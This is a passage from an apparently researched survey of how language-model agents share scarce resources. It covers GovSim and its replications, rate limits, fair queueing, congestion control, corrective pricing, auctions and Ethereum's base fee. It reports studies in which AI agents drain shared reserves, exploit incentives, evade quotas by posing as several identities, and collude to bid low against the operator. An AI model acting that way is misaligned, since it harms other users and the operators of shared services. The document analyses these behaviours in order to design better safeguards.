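The last two columns of the table show whether selfish agents would also have drained the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated an approximate equilibrium for agents that care only about their own supply but give different weights to the future. The patient agents value each round at 95% of the one before, so supply ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as supply now. The impatient agents value each round at 90% of the one before, which lowers that figure to about 35%. The patient agents preserve the reserve in every condition, even though nobody makes them cooperate, so self-interest alone does not explain why the models drained it.

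"Short-sighted" describes the outcome better than the cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning, a partial misunderstanding of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. Simple impatience is also a less convincing explanation because no single degree of it fits Grok's results in both settings. Grok matches the impatient benchmark almost exactly at a renewal of 9.17 kWh, but its gap is nearly four times the benchmark's in the check with faster renewal and higher demand.

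At the highest scarcity, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not improve GPT's or Grok's. The benchmark is limited because its agents follow one constant policy forever and the search for profitable deviations was not exhaustive.

### GovSim and its replications

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that started this line of research. Five copies of a model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fish do not recover. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

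The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. The weaker ones typically emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each, instead of the 120 they would have got with a year of restraint.

In GovSim, unlike in the forest with 64 agents, taking too much is usually a mistake even for a selfish agent. Suppose that four agents take 10 tons of fish a month and the fifth takes 11. The stock at the start of each month then runs 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38, and in the sixth month the agents empty the lake. By taking one extra ton a month, the fifth agent ends up with at most 66 tons instead of 120. It can take more without reducing its later catches only in the last month of the simulation. The one good reason to overfish early is the expectation that the others will, and the agents make their first catch before they can talk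 to each other.

The other GovSim results also suggest that misunderstanding caused much of the depletion. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch from their beliefs about the other agents kept the resource alive longer (R² = 0.82 across models), though this is a correlation and may partly reflect general ability. Agents over-used the resource by 22% more without discussion. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource survived four months longer on average.

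They intended that sentence as moral reasoning of the form "What if everybody does that?" But Silverio et al. (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that the improvement came mainly from the number in the sentence. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Silverio et al. also found that some recent small models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, sustain the resource, so the largest models are no longer the only ones that can.

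*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the original pattern of passes and failures in the fishery, with three runs per setup. The researchers also replaced the fish with household trash that the agents had to clear away, and kept the mathematics the same. Nearly every model then lasted the full 12 months, including GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month of the fishery version. Since the payoffs were the same, the difference must have come from how the models understood the situation.

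Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 persuaded a single GPT-4o-mini to cut its catch, and the lake survived. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the lake survived in one run out of three, and with three copies it collapsed in the first month. Persuasion worked on the agents that overfished once the group could talk, but when there were more of them, they had already taken too much by then.

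Cooperation is harder to sustain when one agent is set on over-using the resource. Piatti and colleagues let four copies of GPT-4o establish a routine over three simulated months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

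More recent work examines the agents' reasoning and their institutions. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a method that prompts agents to work out how their roles relate. In one example, all five agents take 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies whether agents that govern themselves in a GovSim commons can change their institutions during a collapse.

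### What small models and toy games leave out

The failure rates in these studies don't reliably predict how current agents would behave, because GovSim's original results come from 2024 models, and Willis and colleagues used small models at low reasoning effort to save money. A stronger model would probably not empty a lake in the first month for 20 tons of fish. But it would still earn at least 3.93 as the one greedy agent among 64, and it might be better at noticing that opportunity. Better models should therefore reduce the mistakes without removing the failures caused by incentives.

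The games are also much simpler than real deployments. In the forest game, the agents are all the same size and all know that the game ends after 20 rounds (the selfish strategies almost always defect in the last one). Users copy higher earners with no brand loyalty or switching costs. The energy study used one prompt and never mixed models. None of the three basic setups lets an operator throttle the heaviest users, as the owner of an API can.

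Real resources also differ in whether over-use now leaves less for later. Over-cutting a forest does, so a patient agent has some reason to hold back. A congested API may recover within seconds of the traffic stopping, so even an agent that plans ahead has hardly any reason to call less. Reid and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a team of agents shares a pool of API credits that refills once a day. No agent has a reason to conserve, so the credits run out early and every task stalls until the next day, including the tasks of agents that used little.

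### Matching the remedy to the failure

If the agents are short-sighted, better information can help. An operator can publish the sustainable rate of use, or a developer can have the agent forecast its own supply before it acts. The developer has a commercial reason to do this, since a short-sighted agent serves its own user poorly.

None of this works against an incentive failure. A greedy agent in the group of 64 can still do better by exceeding the sustainable harvest, even when it has the exact figure. Information may even make things worse. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that see others over-using a resource may take more themselves. They also expect an organisation whose agents hold back to lose out quickly, so they conclude that whoever governs the shared environment has to enforce the limits, for example through quotas or prices.

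An operator can test whether an agent over-uses a shared resource by mistake or because its incentives reward it. The operator places the agent among scripted agents that always hold back, in a setting where over-use is known to leave an agent worse off over time. If the agent over-uses the resource even there, it is making a mistake, and better information or planning may fix it. If it holds back there but over-uses the resource in a larger group where doing so benefits it, it is following its incentives, and the operator will have to change them.

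A hard cap can work in both cases. In the energy simulation at the highest scarcity, the study's equations imply that a limit of about 2.2 kWh per agent each night would have kept withdrawals from exceeding the amount the reserve could replace. Short-sighted agents would have no good reason to evade this limit, since it protects their own later supply. But an agent that gains from over-use would also gain from evading the cap, for instance by posing as two agents to collect two quotas.

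## Rate limits, quotas and fair queues

A rate limit caps how many requests an agent may make in a given time, and a quota caps its total use over a longer period, such as a day. Both remove the harmful choice. If the operator of the shared API blocks heavy use, no assistant has to trust the others to hold back. Only someone who controls the service can impose such a cap.

### The token bucket

Operators commonly enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each agent has a bucket that holds up to B tokens, and the operator adds r tokens a second until the bucket is full. These tokens are permits to make requests, not the chunks of text, also called tokens, that language models process. Each request uses one token, though an operator can require more for longer requests. If the bucket is empty, the server delays or rejects the request. According to *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026), OpenAI,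 Azure and Anthropic all limit their APIs this way, and a customer with an empty bucket gets error code 429 ("too many requests").

With a bucket of B tokens that refills at r tokens per second, an agent can make at most B + rT requests in T seconds, because it starts with at most B tokens and receives at most rT more. With r = 1 and B = 60, that allows 120 requests in a minute and 3,660 in an hour. The bucket size lets the agent work in bursts, while the refill rate limits its long-run average.

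Limiting each agent does not prevent large combined bursts. If 100 agents each have r = 1 and B = 60, they average at most 100 requests a second in the long run, but together they can send 6,000 at once. A server that handles 100 requests a second would clear that backlog in a minute if the agents then stopped sending. If each agent keeps sending its permitted one request a second, the backlog never shrinks and every new request waits a minute, although no agent has broken its limit. Such a burst is especially likely after an outage, when every bucket is full and every agent has work waiting.

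More room for waiting requests doesn't solve this. In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, Nagle (1985) considered network switches with unlimited memory, handling packets that expire after a set time. Under steady overload, a switch that serves packets in order of arrival sends each one on just before it expires, so the next switch throws them all away. Similarly, if agents give up on a request after 30 seconds and the backlog is a minute long, the server can spend all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for.

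The operator could shrink the buckets to B = 1, which would cut the peak to 100. But an agent that needs 30 quick lookups would then wait 29 seconds even when the server is idle. The operator could also add one bucket for the whole service, with a refill of 100 tokens a second and room for 500. This limits the total, but nine agents with their own full buckets could empty it and leave the other 91 waiting for the refill. The operator therefore needs a rule for dividing capacity when there isn't enough for everyone.

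### Dividing capacity fairly

The usual rule is max-min fairness, which Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) define in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*. No user gets more than it asks for, and within that constraint the smallest allocation is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

Suppose a service has a capacity of 100 units and four agents request 10, 40, 80 and 80. An equal split would give each agent 25, but the first requested only 10. That leaves 90 for the other three, or 30 each. All three requested at least that much, so the final allocation is 10, 30, 30 and 30.

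Exaggerating its needs doesn't help an agent here. One that wants 80 gets 30 whether it asks for 80 or 800. Max-min sharing is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting what it needs, as long as each agent has only one identity. In a Sybil attack, an agent poses as several participants and gets a share for each.

| | Agent A (wants 10) | Agent B (wants 40) | Agent C (wants 80) | Agent D (wants 80) |
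|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identity each | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D uses two | 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| D uses three | 10 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| B, C and D use ten each | 3.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

If D uses two identities, its share rises from 30 to 45, and B and C fall to 22.5 each. B and C can recover their losses by splitting too. Once all three have ten identities each, they get only slightly more than the 30 they started with, while A, the small honest user, loses two thirds of what it needs.

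### Fair queues

A server can share capacity fairly without asking agents what they want. Nagle observed that a first-come-first-served queue gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most, so each sender gains by sending more even as the network slows down for everyone. He proposed giving each sender a separate queue. The switch takes one packet from each queue in turn, skipping empty queues.

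Under this rule, a sender that floods the switch mostly delays itself. Suppose one agent sends 6,000 requests to a server that handles 100 a second, and a moment later another agent sends a single request. The second agent waits a minute for an answer if the two share a queue, but only about two hundredths of a second if each has its own. A sender therefore does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting at each switch instead of flooding it.

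Demers and colleagues noticed that taking turns by packet favours senders with long packets. Their version calculates when each packet would finish if the switch worked on all the queues at once in tiny equal slices, then sends whole packets in order of those times. If one agent's requests take ten units of work and another's take one, the second agent gets about ten requests through for each of the first agent's, so both receive the same amount of work.

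### Adaptive limits and the collapse of 1986

A fixed cap can waste capacity when few agents are active and still be too loose when many are. An adaptive limit changes with congestion. The best-known rule is additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD), in which a sender raises its rate in small fixed steps until it detects congestion, then cuts it by a fixed fraction, usually half.

AIMD also evens out the shares of senders that follow it. Suppose two agents send at rates of 80 and 20 over a link with a capacity of 100. The link overloads, and both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. They then increase by equal amounts until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. After another round they reach 57.5 and 42.5. If both agents detect the overload, each cut halves the gap between their rates, and the equal increases that follow leave it unchanged.

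Internet engineers adopted this rule after a crisis. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that in October 1986 the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) had already described the mechanism. When delays grew longer than the senders' timers allowed, the senders assumed their packets were lost and sent more copies. The copies increased the delays, until the network was carrying each packet several times.

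Jacobson and Mike Karels changed TCP, the software on each computer that manages most internet transfers. A sender now started slowly, set its timer by how much delays varied as well as by their average, waited longer after each failed attempt, and used AIMD to adjust how much data it had in transit. Jacobson tested the last change with four simultaneous transfers over one link. Without it, the senders had to resend 4,000 of 11,000 packets, and the slowest transfer got 0.5 kilobytes a second while the fastest got 8. With it, they resent 89 of 8,281 packets, and the slowest transfer got 4.5 kilobytes a second.

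AIMD is not always the best rule, however. In *Exploring Congestion Control*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) simulated newer versions of TCP that recover more easily from lost packets. In one test, where the available capacity rose and fell abruptly, AIMD used only 52% of it, while a rule that cut the rate by a fixed amount used 96%. When capacity changed more gradually, AIMD did slightly better.

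### Relying on senders to slow down

Jacobson's rules run on the senders' own computers, and nothing in the network forces anyone to use them. Jacobson acknowledged that senders can avoid overloading the network but can't ensure that they share it fairly. Demers and colleagues warned that people might alter their machines' software to get ahead of others. Nagle expected voluntary cooperation to work among a few participants and break down as their number grew. Willis and colleagues later found this pattern in simulated groups of 4 and 64 agents.

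In *Congestion Control Principles*, Floyd (2000) feared a spiral in which vendors sold ever more aggressive "faster TCP". Some web browsers were already getting more capacity more easily, by opening several connections at once. In response, the web's technical standard recommended that browsers open no more than two connections to any server.

One sender that ignores congestion can waste most of a shared link's capacity. In a simulation that Floyd reports, three transfers that slowed down when the link was congested shared it with a sender that never slowed down, and whose receiver could accept only about 9% of the link's capacity. As that sender raised its rate from almost nothing to more than the link could carry, useful traffic fell from 99% of capacity to 11%. The sender gained nothing from most of the increase, because the network dropped its extra packets after carrying them over the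 shared link.

A fair queue would have limited that sender to a quarter of the shared link, but packets that never arrived would still have taken up about a sixth of the link. Floyd therefore concludes that fair queues cannot reliably prevent collapse by themselves, and that senders must also slow down or the network must guarantee delivery. An agent can waste capacity in the same way by using its fair share of a language model to prepare requests that an overloaded database then rejects.

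Whether selfish senders ruin a network depends partly on how it treats their traffic. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues modelled a game in which each sender adjusts its congestion control to get the most data through. The equilibrium was reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP and simple queues, but very inefficient with newer versions. A plausible reason is that the older software had to stop and restart after losing several packets, so excessive sending hurt the sender too. The researchers could restore efficiency with a simple rule for dropping packets that doesn't require the router to keep a record of each sender. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker likewise found that the outcome of selfish behaviour depends crucially on the rule a switch uses to serve its queue.

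### How self-interested agents respond to limits

An agent whose request is rejected can retry immediately. When many agents do this, their retries keep the service overloaded, which is called a retry storm. Nagle described an early version in the telephone network, where devices that rapidly redialled failed calls did so much harm that Brazil banned the devices.

The standard remedy is for each agent to double its wait after each failure and add a random delay, so that agents rejected together don't all return together. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) use this method in *HiveMind*, a scheduler for coding agents that share one API account. With a base delay of one second, an agent waits between one and two seconds after the first failure, two to three after the second, and four to five after the third. The random part is never longer than the base delay, so 1,000 agents rejected at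 the same moment would all make their first retry within the same one-second window. HiveMind therefore makes the retries queue for a limited number of slots. A larger group of independent agents would need a wider random range.

A selfish agent has little reason to wait if the others do, since it can take the next free slot. The operator can change this by counting rejected requests against the agent's allowance. Demers and colleagues did something similar by counting packets dropped from a full queue against their senders. A rejection should count only when the agent exceeded its own limit. Otherwise, honest agents will lose allowance because of the server's faults.

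Quotas that expire create a different problem because agents have no reason to save what is left before a reset. A daily quota of 86,400 requests averages one request a second, but an agent with most of its quota left in the evening loses nothing by using it on searches that its user might want tomorrow. If every quota resets at midnight, agents rush to use them up at the same time. Staggered resets would spread out the requests, and refilling each quota continuously up to a small cap leaves less to use up. Letting agents carry unused quota forward removes the deadline but allows bigger bursts later. Fair queues avoid the problem because an agent with nothing to send doesn't accumulate unused turns, and the other agents use its turn instead.

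Agents may also exaggerate how urgent their work is. If an agent can mark requests as critical without penalty, it gains by marking all of them. HiveMind serves tasks in order of declared priority and, within each priority level, starts with those that have the lowest estimated cost. This suits a single owner with no reason to mislead its own scheduler, but competing principals could inflate the priority or understate the cost. Demers and colleagues relied on observed behaviour instead, giving slightly quicker service to senders that had been using less than their fair share. This helps light users but not a heavy user with one urgent request.

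Split identities are the hardest problem, because the operator has to decide what counts as one user. Demers and colleagues compared ways to share a network's capacity. Giving each program a share encourages people to run more programs, while giving each computer a share penalises computers that serve many people. Giving each sender-receiver pair a share lets a malicious sender crowd out everyone else by contacting many receivers. Demers and colleagues still chose pairs as the best compromise. Nagle acknowledged that his queues had no defence against a sender that used many false addresses.

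The easiest way for an agent to split is to start more sub-agents. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this by giving one share to each root agent, the agent that began the task, and dividing that share between it and its sub-agents. If ten processors serve 20 root agents, each root is entitled to half a processor. A root that starts four sub-agents splits that half five ways, so it and each sub-agent get a tenth of a processor. But a principal that opens a second account and runs another root agent there still doubles its share, unless the operator has an identity system that can link the two accounts.

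### Limits on current agent platforms

Companies that sell access to language models already divide customers into classes of service. Lee and colleagues found offers ranging from processors dedicated to one customer, to reserved capacity, to priority service, to standard service that slows down under load. Cheaper options have longer delays or process requests in bulk.

Companies that run many agents can also set limits among them. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* warns that one agent exceeding its quota can cause throttling for all the others. It recommends tracking each agent's token use, reserving model capacity for agents that need quick answers, and running high-priority agents on separate infrastructure. An alarm can combine the number of active requests, token use and queue length into one score,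 and cut off low-priority agents' access to tools when the score gets too high. Isolation protects important agents, but the capacity reserved for them may sit idle while others wait.

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after three of 11 coding agents sharing an API key failed partway through their work. They estimate that all 11 would have survived if they had been started five seconds apart. In tests on a simulated API, groups of five had no trouble, but in groups of ten or more, 72% to 100% of agents failed without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% with HiveMind.

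Retries account for much of this improvement. In the test with 11 agents, seven failed when the researchers switched off HiveMind's retries, and nine failed when they left on only the cap on simultaneous requests. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, which makes the uncoordinated results look especially bad. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying independently would overload the API again, but they did not include such agents in the comparison. The samples are also small. With every feature on, two of the 11 agents failed in the main test and none in the later one.

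Lee and colleagues tested a system called Duru, which measures how much sharing has slowed each agent down. If a task needs 10 minutes of model time when run alone but takes 30 when three agents share one processor, the agent has received its fair share. If the task takes 45 minutes, it has taken 1.5 times as long as it would with a fair share, and Duru moves the agent forward in the queue. The server calculates this from the waiting time and the work already done, so an agent cannot improve its place by exaggerating how much it has left to do.

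In Lee and colleagues' tests on recorded agent sessions, Duru reduced the 99th-percentile slowdown (the level that only the worst-served 1% of agents exceed) by 44.4% on average. Total output ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the comparison system's. Some of the unfairness Duru corrects comes from efforts to save computing power. For example, a server may keep an agent's earlier work in memory while the agent waits for a tool, which speeds up that agent's next request but can leave others without memory.

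These results show that better scheduling can prevent failures and reduce long waits. They provide much less evidence about conflicting incentives, because HiveMind's agents all had one owner and the agents in Duru's recorded sessions could not change their behaviour to exploit the system.

### What a cap leaves out

Even a limit that nobody evades doesn't reflect how much a request is worth or how much harm it does. In the example with a capacity of 100, suppose that each of B's requests is worth $1 to its user and each of C's and D's is worth one cent. Max-min sharing leaves ten of B's requests unserved while it serves 60 from C and D. Serving those ten in place of ten from C and D would add $10 of value and lose ten cents.

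The harm from an extra request varies just as widely, since it adds far more delay near capacity than at half load. A fixed cap of one request a second blocks harmless requests at quiet times and lets through damaging ones at busy times. An adaptive limit responds to the load but can't identify the most valuable requests. If the operator asked the agents, each would gain by overstating the value of its own requests unless the claim cost it something, as it would under a congestion charge.

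## Prices and auctions for shared capacity

A price gives an agent a reason to send only the requests that are worth more to its user than they cost, and the operator doesn't have to ask which ones those are. Companies that sell access to language models already charge by the token, and sales are growing quickly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. But a flat price per token doesn't rise when the service is nearly full, even though an extra request does far more harm then.

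### Charging for the delay an agent causes

A corrective charge makes each user pay for the harm it does to the others. In the simple queue described earlier, the server handles 100 requests a second on average. At a load of L requests a second, the mean time to an answer is 1/(100 − L) seconds, so the requests that arrive in one second wait L/(100 − L) seconds in total. Raising the load by one request a second adds about 100/(100 − L)² seconds to that total. The sender bears 1/(100 − L) seconds of this, which leaves L/(100 − L)² seconds for everyone else. The last column of the table uses a cost of one cent per second of waiting for every user.

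| Load (requests a second) | Sender's own wait | Delay to others | Corrective charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 cents |
| 90 | 0.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 cents |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 s | 99 cents |

Without a charge, an agent considers only its own wait. At a load of 99, it sends any request worth more than one cent to its user, although each one costs other users 99 cents. With the charge, it sends only requests worth more than a dollar. As agents drop or postpone the rest, the load and the charge fall. At a load of 90, the charge is less than a cent.

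The same reasoning applies to a stock that users can run down. In the forest game with 64 agents, a single greedy agent eventually earns 1.93 more per round than it would by holding back. The other 63 lose about 0.033 each, or 2.06 in total. Charging the greedy agent 2.06 per round would therefore leave it 0.13 worse off than if it held back.

To set these charges, the operator has to know how much users value a second of their time, or how fast the forest regrows. The argument for letting users bid is that they know the value of their own time better than the operator does.

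### Bidding for a share of capacity

Frank Kelly proposed a simple bidding scheme for communication networks in 1997. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, worked out what happens when users bid strategically. Agent i offers to pay x_i. The operator charges everyone the same price p per unit and sells its whole capacity C. If the bids add up to X, the agents together buy X/p units. This must equal C, so p = X/C, and agent i receives

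x_i/p = (x_i/X) × C

An agent that puts up a tenth of the money gets a tenth of the capacity.

Suppose first that every agent treats the price p as fixed. Each one raises its bid until another unit is worth only p to it. Every buyer then values its last unit at p, so moving a unit from one agent to another can't increase the total value. Kelly showed that this outcome gives the highest possible total value, even though the operator never learns anyone's values.

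A large agent will notice, however, that its own bid pushes up the price. If it already has a share s of the capacity, an extra dollar buys it (1 − s)/p units instead of 1/p. It therefore stops bidding when

(value of its last unit) × (1 − s) = p

An agent with a tiny share of the capacity behaves almost as if the price were fixed, while an agent with half the capacity bids as if each unit were worth half its true value.

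In the worst case that Johari and Tsitsiklis found, one agent values capacity at $1 per unit and a very large number of small agents value it at 50 cents. If there is one unit of capacity, the best allocation gives all of it to the first agent, for a total value of $1. But the small agents bid the price up to 50 cents, and the first agent stops raising its bid when 1 × (1 − s) = 0.5, where s is its share of the capacity, so it gets half. The total value is 50 cents from its half and 25 cents from the other half, or three quarters of the best possible.

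The first agent could get a larger share but would gain nothing by it. The small agents' bids add up to 25 cents, so the first agent gets half the capacity by bidding 25 cents. To get three quarters, it would have to bid 75 cents, which is all that share is worth to it.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that strategic bidding never loses more than this 25%, regardless of the number of agents, as long as each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to an agent than the unit before it. The bound also holds for a network in which agents bid separately for each link. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) showed that the loss is at most about 34% when supply can grow at a cost.

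Kelly's scheme also resists Sybil attacks. Under max-min sharing, an agent could raise its allocation from 30 to 45 by posing as two agents. Under Kelly's scheme, an agent that splits a ten-dollar bid evenly among ten accounts gets the same total allocation as it would by bidding ten dollars from one account.

### Auctions that reward honest bids

In Kelly's scheme, a large agent can gain by bidding below its true value. A second-price auction removes that incentive when a single item is for sale. Suppose that three agents value a priority slot at $10, $7 and $4. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if all three bid their true values, the first agent wins and pays $7. If it bid $8 instead, it would still pay $7, and if it bid $6, it would lose a slot worth $10 to it that it could have had for $7. The second agent can win only by bidding more than $10, and it would then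 pay $10 for a slot it values at $7. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is always at least as good as any other bid, which makes the auction strategy-proof.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG) extends this to many items. Agents report what each possible allocation is worth to them, and the operator chooses the one with the highest total. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others get. This payment is the same corrective charge as before, calculated from bids instead of measured delays.

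In the earlier example, the service has a capacity of 100, A wants 10 requests, B wants 40, and C and D want 80 each. Suppose each request is worth $1 to A and B but one cent to C and D. VCG serves A and B in full and leaves 50 units for C and D. Serving B displaces 40 requests worth one cent each, so B pays 40 cents for service worth $40. If C falsely claims that its requests are worth $2 each, it gets all 80, but A and B together lose 30 requests worth $30, and D loses 50 worth 50 cents. C then has to pay $30.50 for service worth 80 cents.

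An agent can never gain by lying about its value. Its net gain is its own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount that its report can't change. The operator maximises the agent's reported value plus the others' reported value, so when the agent reports honestly, the operator maximises that agent's net gain.

This argument applies only to an agent that acts alone and under one name. Suppose an operator sells two processors. The first agent needs both for a job worth $10, and the second would gain $3 from each. If both are honest, the first agent wins. But the second agent could pose as two bidders, each claiming that a single processor is worth $10 to it. The operator then gives one processor to each identity. Neither identity pays anything, because the other bidders' total claimed value would be $10 with or without it. Two real agents could do the same by agreement.

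Finding the best allocation can also be hard, and the argument for honesty fails if the operator settles for one that is merely good. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, for agents buying services that depend on shared resources. A fast method finds the best allocation if the sets of services that depend on each resource are either separate or nested. In simulations, a single partial overlap made the method miss the best allocation in 14.7% of high-load rounds, and agents could then gain by misreporting. The theoretical guarantee of honesty covers only one round at a time, and the proof does not apply when an agent spreads one budget over several tasks. A simple posted price that rose with demand did better than the auction in four of six high-load settings, though the auction did better at medium load.

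### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum has used a posted price of this kind since August 2021. It is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and its users compete for limited room in each new block of transactions. They used to pay whatever they bid, so each user had to guess what the others would offer. A change called EIP-1559 introduced a base fee per unit of "gas", the measure of how much work a transaction requires. A formula updates the fee after every block:

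new fee = old fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target)/target)

A block can hold up to twice the target, so a full block raises the base fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage. Users in a hurry can add a tip. The system destroys the base fee instead of paying it to whoever assembled the block.

*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) found that users waited less time for their transactions after the change and could choose a bid more easily. Some of this improvement may come from letting blocks exceed the target during short bursts. The general level of fees hardly changed, as expected, because the change divided up capacity better but didn't add any. A separate decision later doubled the limit per block in three steps during 2025, from 30 million to 60 million units of gas, according to *More Meters or More Prices?* (2026).

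Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, found that the fee met its goals on average, but that block sizes swung chaotically and the fee adjusted too slowly when demand surged. Under its formula, even if every block is full, the fee takes six blocks to double and 20 blocks (four minutes at one block every 12 seconds) to rise tenfold. An API that a burst of agents can overload within a second would need a much faster rule, but a price that moves in larger steps overshoots more easily.

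The formula responds to how full the blocks are and not to the harm a delay causes, so the fee also isn't a corrective charge in the strict sense. Nor is the fee based on what users would pay. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (2026) makes this point about a related fee that Ethereum charges for storing data: a fixed rule moves the price towards a target quantity without measuring demand, so the cost of the rule depends on how strongly users respond to price. Somebody still has to choose the target. And since one base fee covers every resource that a transaction uses, it can't rise for the scarce ones alone. A flat price per token has the same weakness if memory runs short on a server while its processors are idle.

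Real fees, however, have shown the same pattern as the delays in the earlier table. Donmez and Karaivanov, whose work is summarised in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026), found that before EIP-1559, fees rose sharply once blocks were more than 90% full.

### How language-model agents bid and report

A strategy-proof rule helps only if agents recognise that honesty is their best strategy, or are honest anyway. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in markets without money, where a central procedure matches participants to jobs, high schools or nursery places according to the preferences they report. The agents generally reached more stable and efficient matches through such procedures than by negotiating freely, and they reported their preferences honestly much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments.

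The agents' honesty did not closely follow their incentives, though. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure, did not always produce more honest reports than another procedure under which an agent can gain by lying. The agents may simply have been inclined to answer truthfully, and an operator can't rely on that inclination in an agent whose developer has optimised it to win.

Agents given a hint can also learn to bid low together. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play Kelly's bidding game. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Others played ten rounds and were told in their prompt that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, they would get the same capacity for less. The prompt also suggested signalling with a low bid and punishing anyone who exploited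 it. In one two-player run, both agents began at the equilibrium bid of 0.5 and earned 0.5 each. They then cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2, and the lower bidder reasoned that they would earn 0.9 each if both bid 0.1.

Yao and colleagues describe this as cooperation that approaches the social optimum, but they leave the seller out of their total. Two equal agents each get half the capacity at either bid, so the lower bids create no extra value and only reduce the operator's income from 1 to 0.2. An operator would call this collusion. It would do real damage if the agents' needs differed, because equal low bids would not direct capacity to whichever agent values it most.

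Their second game, based on Cournot's model of competition, is closer to a true commons if the price stands for a real cost such as delay. The cost per unit equals the total quantity that both agents take, and each unit is worth 15. Two selfish agents take 5 units and earn 25 each, but if both take only 3.75, they earn 28.1 each. One agent cut its quantity in the second round, the other followed, and by round five both were taking 3.75. When the researchers made one agent take 5.625, the other retaliated by taking 5, then returned to 3.75 as soon as the first cut its quantity. Cooperation ended before the last round, when the agents had little left to gain from it.

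It was also fragile in ways that matter for larger deployments. When agents could see only the total and not what each other agent did, they behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. The agents also switched abruptly to selfish play when their valuations were far apart.

### Agents that read the pricing rules

An agent can read a platform's published rules and act on them more readily than most people would. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated a day of ride-hailing in Manhattan with 500 drivers, each a language-model agent told to maximise its own income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to zones short of cars, and offered more when the shortage was worse. It chose the zones by where it had just lost customers (the reactive policy) or by a demand forecast (the anticipatory policy). The drivers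 saw either no rules or a plain-language description of them, as detailed as an EU directive on platform work requires.

When drivers knew the rules, they declined about 25% of offers under both policies, down from 80%. This cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive policy and nothing under the anticipatory one. Drivers who didn't know the reactive rule had turned down most of the paid moves, but many had then driven to the same places unpaid. Once they understood the rule, they accepted the payments, but the extra paid moves brought in no extra fares. Drivers' average income also fell slightly.

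When only some drivers used an agent, the policy also affected whether they gained at other drivers' expense. Under the reactive policy, drivers with agents gained mostly by taking fares from drivers who followed the platform's instructions, while under the anticipatory policy they served passengers the platform would otherwise have lost.

The simulated drivers could not go offline, which rules out a familiar way of gaming such prices. Wang and Fielbaum review earlier research that describes drivers logging off together to create a shortage, then returning when fares rise. In one theoretical model, this produces repeated price cycles, which a price floor removes. Agents that supply computing capacity could try the same thing if the price rises with scarcity.

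### Incentives that work all at once or not at all

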